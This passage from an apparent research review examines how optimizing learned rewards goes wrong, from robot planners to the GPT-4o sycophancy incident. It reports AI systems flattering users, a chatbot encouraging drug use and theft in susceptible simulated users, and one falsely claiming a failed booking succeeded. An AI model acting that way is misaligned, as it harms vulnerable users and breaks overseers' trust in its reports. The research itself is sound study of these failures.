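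In this example the user's choices fit the logistic curve perfectly, but with the wrong values. Sometimes no values fit perfectly. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that with unlimited data the learner then finds the closest fit, measured by KL divergence and weighted by how often the dataset compares each pair. Suppose a rater prefers A to B and B to C 80 percent of the time, but is evenly split between A and C. If the dataset contains all three pairs equally often, the fitted model predicts that the rater prefers A to B 60 percent of the time. If it compares A with C only a tenth as often as the other pairs, the model predicts 76 percent. The rewards learned from the same rater therefore depend on how often the developers collected each comparison.

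Errors in a learner's model of the world can have the same effect. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) adds a separate term for the learner's wrong beliefs about what it can't observe to the usual estimation error. Averaging over many raters also doesn't remove a bias they share, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues for raters in distress.

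A proxy may also be too simple to represent the right reward, whatever labels it is trained on. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes reward models as lossy compressions of human aims that can give a valid proof and a fabricated one the same score. Gao and colleagues mainly varied this kind of error when they changed the size of the proxy.

Estimation error alone limits how much optimization can achieve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, assume that the true values of possible answers are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and that a share p of the answers is relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that

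gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. The data contain no information about any other answers, so a policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The best of m normally distributed values is roughly σ√(2 log m) above average, so if p is 1 percent, going from ten thousand comparisons to a million raises the data limit by only 37 percent. The limit from K arises because raising the mean of a normal distribution by x standard deviations takes a KL divergence of x²/2.

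To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score over all n up to 8,192 grew almost exactly in line with √(log M). The pattern held when noise flipped a third of the labels, though log M then fit the smallest proxy's results just as well. The noise followed the logistic formula that the proxy's training assumes, so the learner had the right model of the rater.

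The theory explains why gains level off but not why they reverse. When a policy optimizes a statistically ideal estimate of the reward, optimizing harder doesn't lower the true reward on average. The declines that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from proxies that fall short of this ideal.

### Robots that plan against a learned reward

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, looked for the same decline in robot control. Their planner starts from a policy that imitates recorded behavior. Before each action, it generates 256 noisy variations of that policy's plan, simulates each for 20 steps and scores it with a learned reward. It then averages the variations, weighting each by exp(score / λ), and carries out the first action of the average.

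At a high temperature λ, the planner weights all variations about equally. As λ approaches zero, it follows the top-scoring variation, which amounts to best-of-256. Bakshi and Bose call λ = 3 gentle search and λ = 0.01 hard search. In the main tests the planner had an exact simulator, so mistakes about physics did not affect the results.

For the two simulated robots that walk, a two-legged "cheetah" and a one-legged hopper, the researchers used 2,000 pairs of recordings with crowd-sourced labels, which agreed with the true ranking on 73 and 64 percent of pairs, respectively. In the other main tasks, a robot arm has to open a drawer, slide a plate or open a window. For these, a simulated rater with Boltzmann noise labeled up to 2,000 pairs and agreed with the true ranking on 86 to 88 percent. The two researchers also labeled several hundred drawer and plate pairs themselves, watching the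 clips side by side in random order. The table shows the average true return.

| Controller | Cheetah, crowd labels | Hopper, crowd labels | Drawer, 500 simulated labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 simulated labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating policy, no planner | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Planner with equal weights | 233 | 418 | 852 | 852 | 1,051 |
| Learned reward, gentle search | 480 | 468 | 707 | 851 | 950 |
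| Learned reward, hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| True reward, hard search | 980 | 396 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |
| Learned reward, calibrated search | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |

In every column, hard search against the learned reward does worse than both gentle search and the imitating policy. With the true reward, hard search beats the imitating policy everywhere except on the hopper, which often falls because the planner looks only 20 steps ahead. On the window task, by contrast, hard search against a learned reward raised the return from 295 with equal weights to between 375 and 392.

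When the reward was trained on 300 human labels, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs of hard search. The labels agreed with the true ranking on 97.6 percent of the pairs in which the person saw a difference, and the learned reward was 97 percent accurate on held-out pairs, the highest in the study. The arm pulled about 10 centimeters short of the handle. With simulated labels, the arm sometimes came to rest in a corner that the recordings never covered and that the learned reward rated highly.

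More labels helped in some tasks. With 2,000 simulated labels, hard search became safe on the drawer task, but on the plate task it still cut the return from 977 to 319. The effect persisted when the planner used a learned simulator or scored camera images instead of exact positions.

Within each task, the change in true return roughly followed a·d − b·d², the same form as the best-of-n curve for language models. True return rose and then fell for the walking robots, but it fell from the start on the drawer and plate tasks with 500 labels. The robot results did not fit the weak evidence Gao and colleagues had found that proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust. One drawer reward was 88 percent accurate on held-out pairs, but its correlation with true return was 0.07 among the candidate plans. The hopper's reward had a correlation with true return of 0.08 on the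 recordings but 0.66 among the planner's proposals.

### How much search the evidence supports

Bakshi and Bose derive a limit on search from the errors in those proposals. Let wᵢ be the weight of plan i relative to equal weighting, s the standard deviation of these weights, and σ the standard deviation of the reward's errors across the proposals. Then

true gain ≥ gain in score − σ · s

The difference between the two gains is the average of (wᵢ − 1) times the error of plan i, which is at most σ · s by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. An error that is the same for all plans does no harm, because it doesn't change their order.

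Suppose the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and σ is 0.25. The best of 256 plans scores about 2.8 above average, but s is 16, so the guaranteed gain is 2.8 − 0.25 × 16 = −1.2. If the planner instead divides the weight equally among the top 64 plans, it gains only 1.3 in score, but s falls to 1.7 and the guaranteed gain is about 0.8. This limit loosens as the planner searches harder, like the limit on overestimates for best-of-n. If σ is at least as large as the scores' standard deviation, no amount of search guarantees a gain. Otherwise, the best guarantee comes from weights that rise linearly with the score above some cutoff, at a temperature that depends on σ.

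To estimate σ, a person picks the better plan in each of 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals. If the learned reward matches a fraction c of these choices, its correlation with the true reward is about sin(π(c − ½)), assuming normal distributions. For example, 70 percent agreement gives a correlation of 0.59. If agreement is 50 percent or less, the planner gives all plans equal weight.

When the true return ranked these pairs (last row of the table), every run on the drawer and plate tasks succeeded. Bakshi and Bose call this the safest of their remedies, but on those tasks it did no better than equal weights, and running the imitating policy alone did better than either. It protected mostly by searching less. It beat both baselines on the hopper, but on the window task it gave up some of the gain that harder search would have brought.

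Other remedies worked only in some settings. Averaging five learned rewards and subtracting a penalty for their disagreement raised the drawer return from 504 to 801 with simulated labels, but only from 216 to 261 with human ones. The five rewards were learned from the same labels, so they shared many mistakes.

Labeling the planner's own behavior helped most. When the researchers used half of their 500 simulated labels on recordings of the planner, hard search scored 834 instead of 504, and 975 with the disagreement penalty as well. This beat the imitating policy and roughly matched the result of using 2,000 labels on the original recordings. Gao and colleagues predict a similar benefit for language models. Their formula gives an extra gold score of β · d · log k if developers collect new labels in k rounds and α and β stay the same. But new labels from the same source only bring the proxy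 closer to that source's judgments.

### Minimizing regret under an uncertain reward

Another approach changes what the system optimizes. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) allows the true reward for a prompt to differ from the proxy by a total of at most δ across all answers. The method then chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case regret.

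Suppose the proxy scores three answers at 1, 0.8 and 0, and δ is 1. Always giving the first answer risks a regret of 0.8, since the second answer's true value could be 1.8. The method gives the first answer 60 percent of the time and the second 40 percent, which limits the regret to 0.48. The more common approach, maximizing the worst-case value, would give each of these two answers half the time, even though the first has a higher proxy score. Wang and colleagues prove that if the proxy ranks the answers correctly, minimizing worst-case regret always achieves at least as much true value as maximizing worst-case value.

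They also prove that the regret, compared with the best policy within a fixed distance of the starting one, is at most 2εC. ε is a limit on the proxy's average error, with each answer weighted by its frequency in the training data. C depends on how much the truly best policy differs from policies that would be best under other possible rewards. It is the largest difference in how often two such policies give an answer, relative to that answer's frequency in the data. If they differ by 10 percentage points on an answer that made up one in 10,000 of the data, C is at least 1,000, so even an ε of 0.001 permits a regret of 2. The guarantee also holds only if the true reward is among the possible ones.

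In the main test, a language model with half a billion parameters learned from a proxy that agreed with a separate gold model on 85.7 percent of pairs. The table shows each method's highest gold score and its proxy score at that point, both relative to the starting policy.

| Method | Peak gold score | Proxy score at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| Worst-case regret, simpler version | 1.17 | 2.42 |
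| Ordinary reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (PPO) | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Average of five proxies | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 |

The method raised the peak but did not remove over-optimization, since even at its best point the proxy overstated the gain by 1.10. All the methods did about equally well with a proxy that agreed with the gold model on 95.2 percent of pairs. When agreement was 73.6 percent, over-optimization was more severe and the methods differed more. The algorithm only approximates the theory, because it uses only 16 sampled answers per prompt. Wang and colleagues also tuned it using gold scores, so tuning it in real use would require a judge more reliable than the proxy.

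### Which error each experiment contains

All of these experiments include estimation error, but few include a wrong model of the rater.

| Experiment | Source of the labels | Wrong model of the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Over-optimization curves of 2022 | Larger reward model | Noise level only |
| Gains from up to 300,000 comparisons | Larger reward model | Noise level only, or none |
| Robot arm, simulated labels | Boltzmann-rational simulated rater | None |
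| Robots, human labels | Crowd workers and the two researchers | Some, of unknown size |
| Worst-case regret | Separate reward model | Noise level only |

"Noise level only" means that the gold model always prefers the answer it scores higher, while the proxy's training assumes occasional slips. This doesn't reverse any preference. (The regret experiment's proxies at 73.6 and 95.2 percent agreement were ready-made models that had not learned from the gold model's labels, so their errors may have other sources as well.)

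An experiment that treats a rater's judgments as the truth can't detect the rater's own bias. One example is the user whose assistant searches for offers, one in a thousand of which is a trap that looks good in the moment. If an experiment used this user's impulsive judgments as its gold standard, the score would keep rising long after the accepted offers had begun to get worse by the user's reflective judgment. The curves for language models are therefore good evidence that optimizing a flawed reward harder can turn a gain into a loss, but they don't show how much harm a small error in a model of human rationality would do.

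The robot experiments come closer, because the true return doesn't depend on any rater. For the drawer, Bakshi and Bose kept the same 300 pairs and replaced the person's labels with the true order. Hard search then opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, compared with none of 20 using the person's labels. Using the true order of only the pairs the person had decided also led to no successes, so the person's few wrong labels didn't explain the failures. TheSOURCE of the improvement was the order of the 55 pairs in which the person saw no difference. More labels from the same people may not supply that order, and 500 labels from both researchers did no better than 300 from one. On the plate task, however, human labels gave a much better result than simulated labels on the same pairs, 1,066 against 499. Neither comparison varies the size of a bias step by step, as a test of slight misspecification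 would need to.

The researchers also tried calibrating the search with human rankings instead of the true return. One researcher had provided the labels that trained the drawer reward. When that researcher also ranked the 100 calibration pairs, the planner searched too hard and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other researcher's rankings, it barely searched and succeeded in all 10. Correcting for ties in the first researcher's rankings also led to 10 successes, so ties explain at least part of the failure. Bakshi and Bose prove that a calibrator's independent mistakes make the planner more cautious, while mistakes shared with the learned reward can make it search too hard.

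## Approval taken as a sign of benefit in language models

Most people like answers that help them, so developers who train language models on people's ratings treat approval as benefit plus random noise. This model of human behavior is nearly accurate, but people also like to hear that they are right. A language model that learns this can become sycophantic, flattering users or agreeing with them when it should correct them.

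Suppose raters pick an agreeing answer 55 percent of the time when a correction would do the user just as much good. In the standard logistic model, these choices have log-odds of log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, so the learned reward is the benefit plus a bonus of 0.2 for agreement. If a correction benefits the user by 0.1 more than agreement does, the learned reward is still 0.1 higher for agreement. A model that agrees in 20 percent of its answers before training will agree in 40 percent after optimization with a penalty weight of 0.1, and in 97 percent with a weight of 0.02.

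The model's behavior changes completely, but the user loses only 0.1 per answer. A system that fully optimizes this reward never chooses agreement when a correction is worth over 0.2 more to the user. A slight preference for agreement can therefore do great harm only if the bonus is much larger for some people or situations, or if raters overlook much of the harm.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly people favor agreement in three public collections of comparisons. An AI grader scored each answer from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). When two answers had different scores, raters picked the more agreeable one 59 percent of the time in two collections and 52 percent in the third. These figures overstate the bias, because users are often right and deserve agreement.

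The average also combines results that vary widely between datasets. When users made false claims about moral or personal matters, voters on the public website Chatbot Arena preferred the more agreeable answer 23 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The difference was 3 points among Anthropic's paid raters and −2 points in a dataset with annotators from five countries.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

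OpenAI trains the models in ChatGPT on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. In an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

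A small shift in the weights on two reward signals can reverse the behavior that training encourages. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction 0.3 higher than agreement, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score agreement 0.5 higher. With 70 percent of the weight on the primary signal and the rest on the ratings, the combined reward for a correction is 0.06 higher. With 60 percent on the primary signal, the reward for agreement is 0.02 higher, and strong optimization pushes the model toward agreement.

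The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI had not caught this in its tests before the launch. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of the ones it used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and launched the update.

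The A/B test was a poor safeguard because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on a test of approval, whether or not it helps anyone. The robot planner in the drawer task had a similar problem when the same person labeled its training data and calibrated its search.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. It later added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches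 over behavioral problems even when A/B tests look good.

The incident shows that optimizing for approval can go wrong in a product with 500 million weekly users. It can't show that a slight modeling error was enough to cause the problem, because OpenAI never measured how far thumbs-up ratings depart from what benefits people. OpenAI also didn't publish the weights of the signals or compare versions optimized more and less strongly. It made several changes at once and described its account of the causes as an early assessment.

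### Flattery under stronger selection

Controlled experiments can vary the strength of optimization. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) first analyzed 15,000 human comparisons to find which kinds of answers raters preferred. A language model described each pair of answers by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. No single feature changed the probability that a rater would choose an answer by more than about 6 percentage points, but matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

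The researchers then had a preference model choose the best of up to 32 answers. Anthropic had used this model to train its assistant Claude 2, and it had learned partly from the same comparisons. As the number of answers grew, the chosen answers agreed less with users' mistaken beliefs and repeated fewer of their mistakes, such as attributing a poem to the wrong poet. During its reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 came to repeat users' mistakes more often and to praise texts more when the user liked them.

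A harder test used 266 common misconceptions and a model instructed to be sycophantic. Using Claude 2's preference model to pick the best of 4,096 answers made the answers more truthful on average, but on the hardest misconceptions about 75 percent of the chosen answers were still sycophantic. An ideal judge that always prefers the truth would have reduced this to about 25 percent, so flaws in the preference model accounted for much of the remaining sycophancy.

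Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain why results can go either way. With a penalty weight w, optimization changes the odds of agreement as follows:

new odds = old odds · (average of exp(reward/w) over agreeing answers) / (average of exp(reward/w) over correcting answers)

Weak optimization shifts a model toward whichever kind of answer has the higher average reward. With unlimited comparisons that fit the logistic model, agreement has the higher average reward exactly when raters' log-odds favor it on average.

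A test of this used a set of factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply, with 64 answers to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. As n grew, best-of-n selection made sycophancy more common on these questions and less common on the rest. The average across all questions can therefore improve while the answers to a large minority of them get worse.

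The average reward is a less reliable guide under strong optimization, because rare answers with extreme scores can dominate. Suppose every correction scores 1, while agreeing answers score 0 except for one in a thousand, which scores 10. If the model starts by agreeing half the time, a penalty weight of 2 lowers agreement to 41 percent, but stronger optimization, with a weight of 1, raises it to 89 percent. A developer who tested only a weight of 2 would conclude that training reduces sycophancy.

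Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop optimization from increasing it. In this example, the penalty is zero at the weaker setting and 2.1 at the stronger one, so a penalty that works for one model may be too small for the next. They did not train a model with this penalty, which requires a detector that recognizes agreement with a false belief. A system under strong optimization may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

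Bhattacharjee and colleagues tracked how such an effect grew during training. Their raters were AI judges, each with written instructions to emphasize a value such as supportiveness or social harmony. Some of these instructions turned out to reward agreement. The judge for social harmony, for example, was instructed to reward answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong. For each of 20 values, the researchers trained one copy of a small language model with a judge that emphasized the value and another with a judge that emphasized its opposite.

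| Training steps | Extra inappropriate agreement when the judge emphasized the value |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 percentage points |
| 250 | 1.07 |
| 500 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 2.95 |

The gap kept widening but was still modest after 1,000 steps, at 39.9 against 36.9 percent. The researchers had also picked values that were likely to make a judge favor sycophancy. With 20 random values, the effect went in both directions. A larger effect appeared in a separate test without training, where placing a short profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models.

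### Users who are easy to sway

A few users can give a very large bonus for agreement even when the average bonus is small. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens if a system can identify those users. They trained an open 8-billion-parameter model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about urges such as taking drugs or stealing. Most rated sound advice highly, but a minority rewarded the chatbot for encouraging those urges.

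When 2 percent of users belonged to this minority, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their background and encouraged their harmful urges, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. Most of these users' descriptions suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the effect also appeared when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility. As with the one offer in a thousand that exploits a shopper's impatience, a low average error didn't prevent the harm. The chatbot also didn't have to search for rare options, because it could adapt its answer to each user.

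The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme until the ratings stopped rising. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference from the original model. Mixing in safety data improved the scores on those tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up three quarters of the training examples.

Filtering out harmful conversations had mixed results. In another setting, the chatbot had to book travel with a tool that failed, and it learned to tell users falsely that the booking had succeeded. When a second model removed such conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking.

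The users in these experiments were simulated, and for the susceptible ones, the assumption that approval indicates benefit was badly wrong. The study shows that averaging over all users does not always remove an error confined to a few of them.

Some evidence suggests that real ratings contain errors of this kind. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that they might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for harm. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers mostly assessed potential rather than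 actual harm, since transcripts seldom reveal what users value or do afterward.

### Giving suspect comparisons less weight

Horter and colleagues lower β according to a language model's estimate, D, of the probability that a bias influenced the comparison:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−30 · (0.4 − D)))

A comparison with D = 0.3 gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.5 gets a β of 0.05. In the main experiment, each training question had three labels favoring a biased answer and one favoring the correct answer.

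Lowering β for everyone can't help with such data. If g is the learned reward of the correct answer minus that of the biased one, a fixed β gives g = −(log 3)/β, which is negative whatever β is. With a separate β for each label, training minimizes

−log σ(β₁ · g) − 3 · log σ(−β₂ · g)

where σ is the logistic function, β₁ belongs to the correct label and β₂ to the biased ones. At g = 0, the slope of this expression is (3β₂ − β₁)/2, so the learner comes to prefer the correct answer only if β₁ is more than three times β₂. The method therefore needs a judge that can tell the two kinds of label apart, and at least some raters who avoid the bias.

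The results fit this account. On 2,900 test questions covering 29 biases, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 42.4 percent correctly before training, 1.8 percent after training with a fixed β and 67.6 percent after training with an adjusted β. The adjusted method still reached 53.5 percent with five biased labels for every correct one. It outperformed the fixed β by more than 80 points on the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85 percent accuracy, but by at most 1 point on the four where the judge was close to guessing. For each bias, Horter and colleagues had also used 20 examples with known answers to check whether the judge tended to be wrong, and had reversed its scores if it did.

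They didn't vary the strength of optimization, so it is unknown whether the gain would last under stronger optimization. The model could only answer A or B, so a stronger optimizer would have had no unusual answers to find.

### Harm that raters overlook

Raters may also fail to notice what matters. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, assumes that

log-odds of a choice = η + β · Δ

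where Δ is the difference in value that the rater would see after careful thought, β is the attention that the comparison receives and η is a default tendency, such as a taste for agreement. Unlike in the usual model, β can differ from one pair of answers to the next.

Suppose a flattering answer does 5 units more harm than a correction, but raters notice only 2 percent of the difference. The harm then lowers the log-odds of their picking the flattering answer by 0.1, and a bonus of 0.2 for agreement outweighs it. Raters pick the flattering answer 52.5 percent of the time, the same rate as in the example at the beginning of this section, where they noticed the whole difference but it was only 0.1. A system that optimizes the learned reward would choose flattery in both cases, doing 0.1 units more harm than a correction in the earlier case and 5 units more in this one. Xing proves that no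 amount of such data can separate value, attention and default tendencies without further assumptions.

Uneven attention can mislead a learner even when raters have no default tendency and most of them prefer the better answer in every pair. In a version of Xing's example, answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. Raters choose A over B 60 percent of the time, A over C 60 percent and B over C 88 percent, because the flaw in C is easier to see next to B. The logistic model can't fit all three figures, and its closest fit ranks B above A. Choosing B instead of A loses half the range in value between the best and worst answers.

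If a learner knows how much attention raters pay and that they have no default tendency, it can make up for low attention with more labels, but it needs a great many. To determine which of two answers is better with at most a 5 percent chance of error, it needs at least

3.24 / (β² · Δ²)

labels. For a difference of 1, this is at least 324 labels at an attention of 0.1 and 32,400 at 0.01.

Xing looked for traces of uneven attention in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 32 language models. If one reward explains all the choices, the log-odds around any loop (A over B, B over C, C over A) add up to zero. In the votes, 4.2 percent of the variation didn't fit any single reward, while Xing would expect 2.5 percent from sampling noise. Mixing different voters and questions could also produce this excess, so it doesn't prove limited attention is the cause.

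In Xing's analysis, the reward is wrong even with unlimited data. The analysis involves no optimization and doesn't measure how much value a system would lose by pursuing that reward. But it suggests that strong optimization may cause trouble, because a system that searches for high ratings is rewarded for finding answers whose flaws are hard to see. Helping raters notice such flaws would then do more good than collecting more ratings.

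### What raters think the system can do

A rater's approval can also depend on a belief about the system. Someone may approve of a fast route along a cliff because they expect the driver to be skilled, but a clumsy driver who learns from that approval will go over the edge. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, assume that raters judge each action by what they think the system will do afterward. If a rater misjudges the value of one action by δ, and the system then follows all the rater's preferences, the system loses at most

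δ / (1 − γ)

compared with what it could have learned from a rater with ideal beliefs. (They give the same limit for several misjudged actions, using the largest δ, but the loss can be twice as large if the rater underrates the best action and overrates another.) The limit already assumes that the system follows the preferences fully, so stronger optimization can't push the loss beyond it. With a discount rate of 0.99, however, an error of 0.1 permits a loss of 10.

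The experiment used a small grid with cliffs. An agent took random actions a fixed share of the time, and simulated raters assumed a share that could differ from the true one. The table shows the agent's average return after training.

| Randomness that raters assumed | Agent never random | 10% random | 30% random | 50% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
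| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Raters who thought a flawless agent acted randomly 10 percent of the time cut its return by more than half. Accurate beliefs gave the best result in three of the four columns. But for an agent that did act randomly 10 percent of the time, raters who believed it was flawless did better than raters who had accurate beliefs.

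To test whether real people's preferences depend on such beliefs, the researchers showed some participants a video of a self-driving car driving well and others a video of one crashing. All of them then compared pairs of clips that showed faster and more cautious driving. After exclusions, each group had 46 people. Those who saw the crash preferred cautious driving more often, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.015). Neither group differed significantly from a third group that saw no video first.

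Dandekar and colleagues didn't train a system on these people's preferences or vary the strength of optimization in the grid. Training also changes what a system can do, so a rater's belief about the system may be accurate at the start and wrong by the end. They therefore suggest collecting preferences in rounds and showing raters representative examples of the system's current behavior before each round.
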